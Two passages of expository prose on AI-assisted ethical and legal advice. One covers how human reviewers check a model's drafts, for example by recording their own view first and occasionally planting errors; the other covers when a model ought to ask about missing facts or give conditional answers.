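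Reviewers should write down a provisional view before they read the model's draft. Otherwise they may adopt its verdict, as many people did with the footbridge dilemma. They should also open every source the draft cites. If a reviewer never changes a draft, the institution can occasionally plant an error to check whether the reviewer is still reading or the drafts are just very good. The institution should also tell the people affected that a model took part, and give them the name of someone they can complain to.

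A model should point out a missing fact whenever that fact could plausibly change its verdict. To judge whether the woman with the ticket may cancel, it should ask whether her sister could find someone else, but it usually need not ask which band is playing. If the user can't supply the fact, the model can give a conditional answer. The patient with the possible negligence claim, for example, may not know what her doctor's notes say. A good reply would explain how the answer depends on them and how she can get a copy. It should also warn her about the deadline for making a claim, because she could lose a good case while waiting for the notes.
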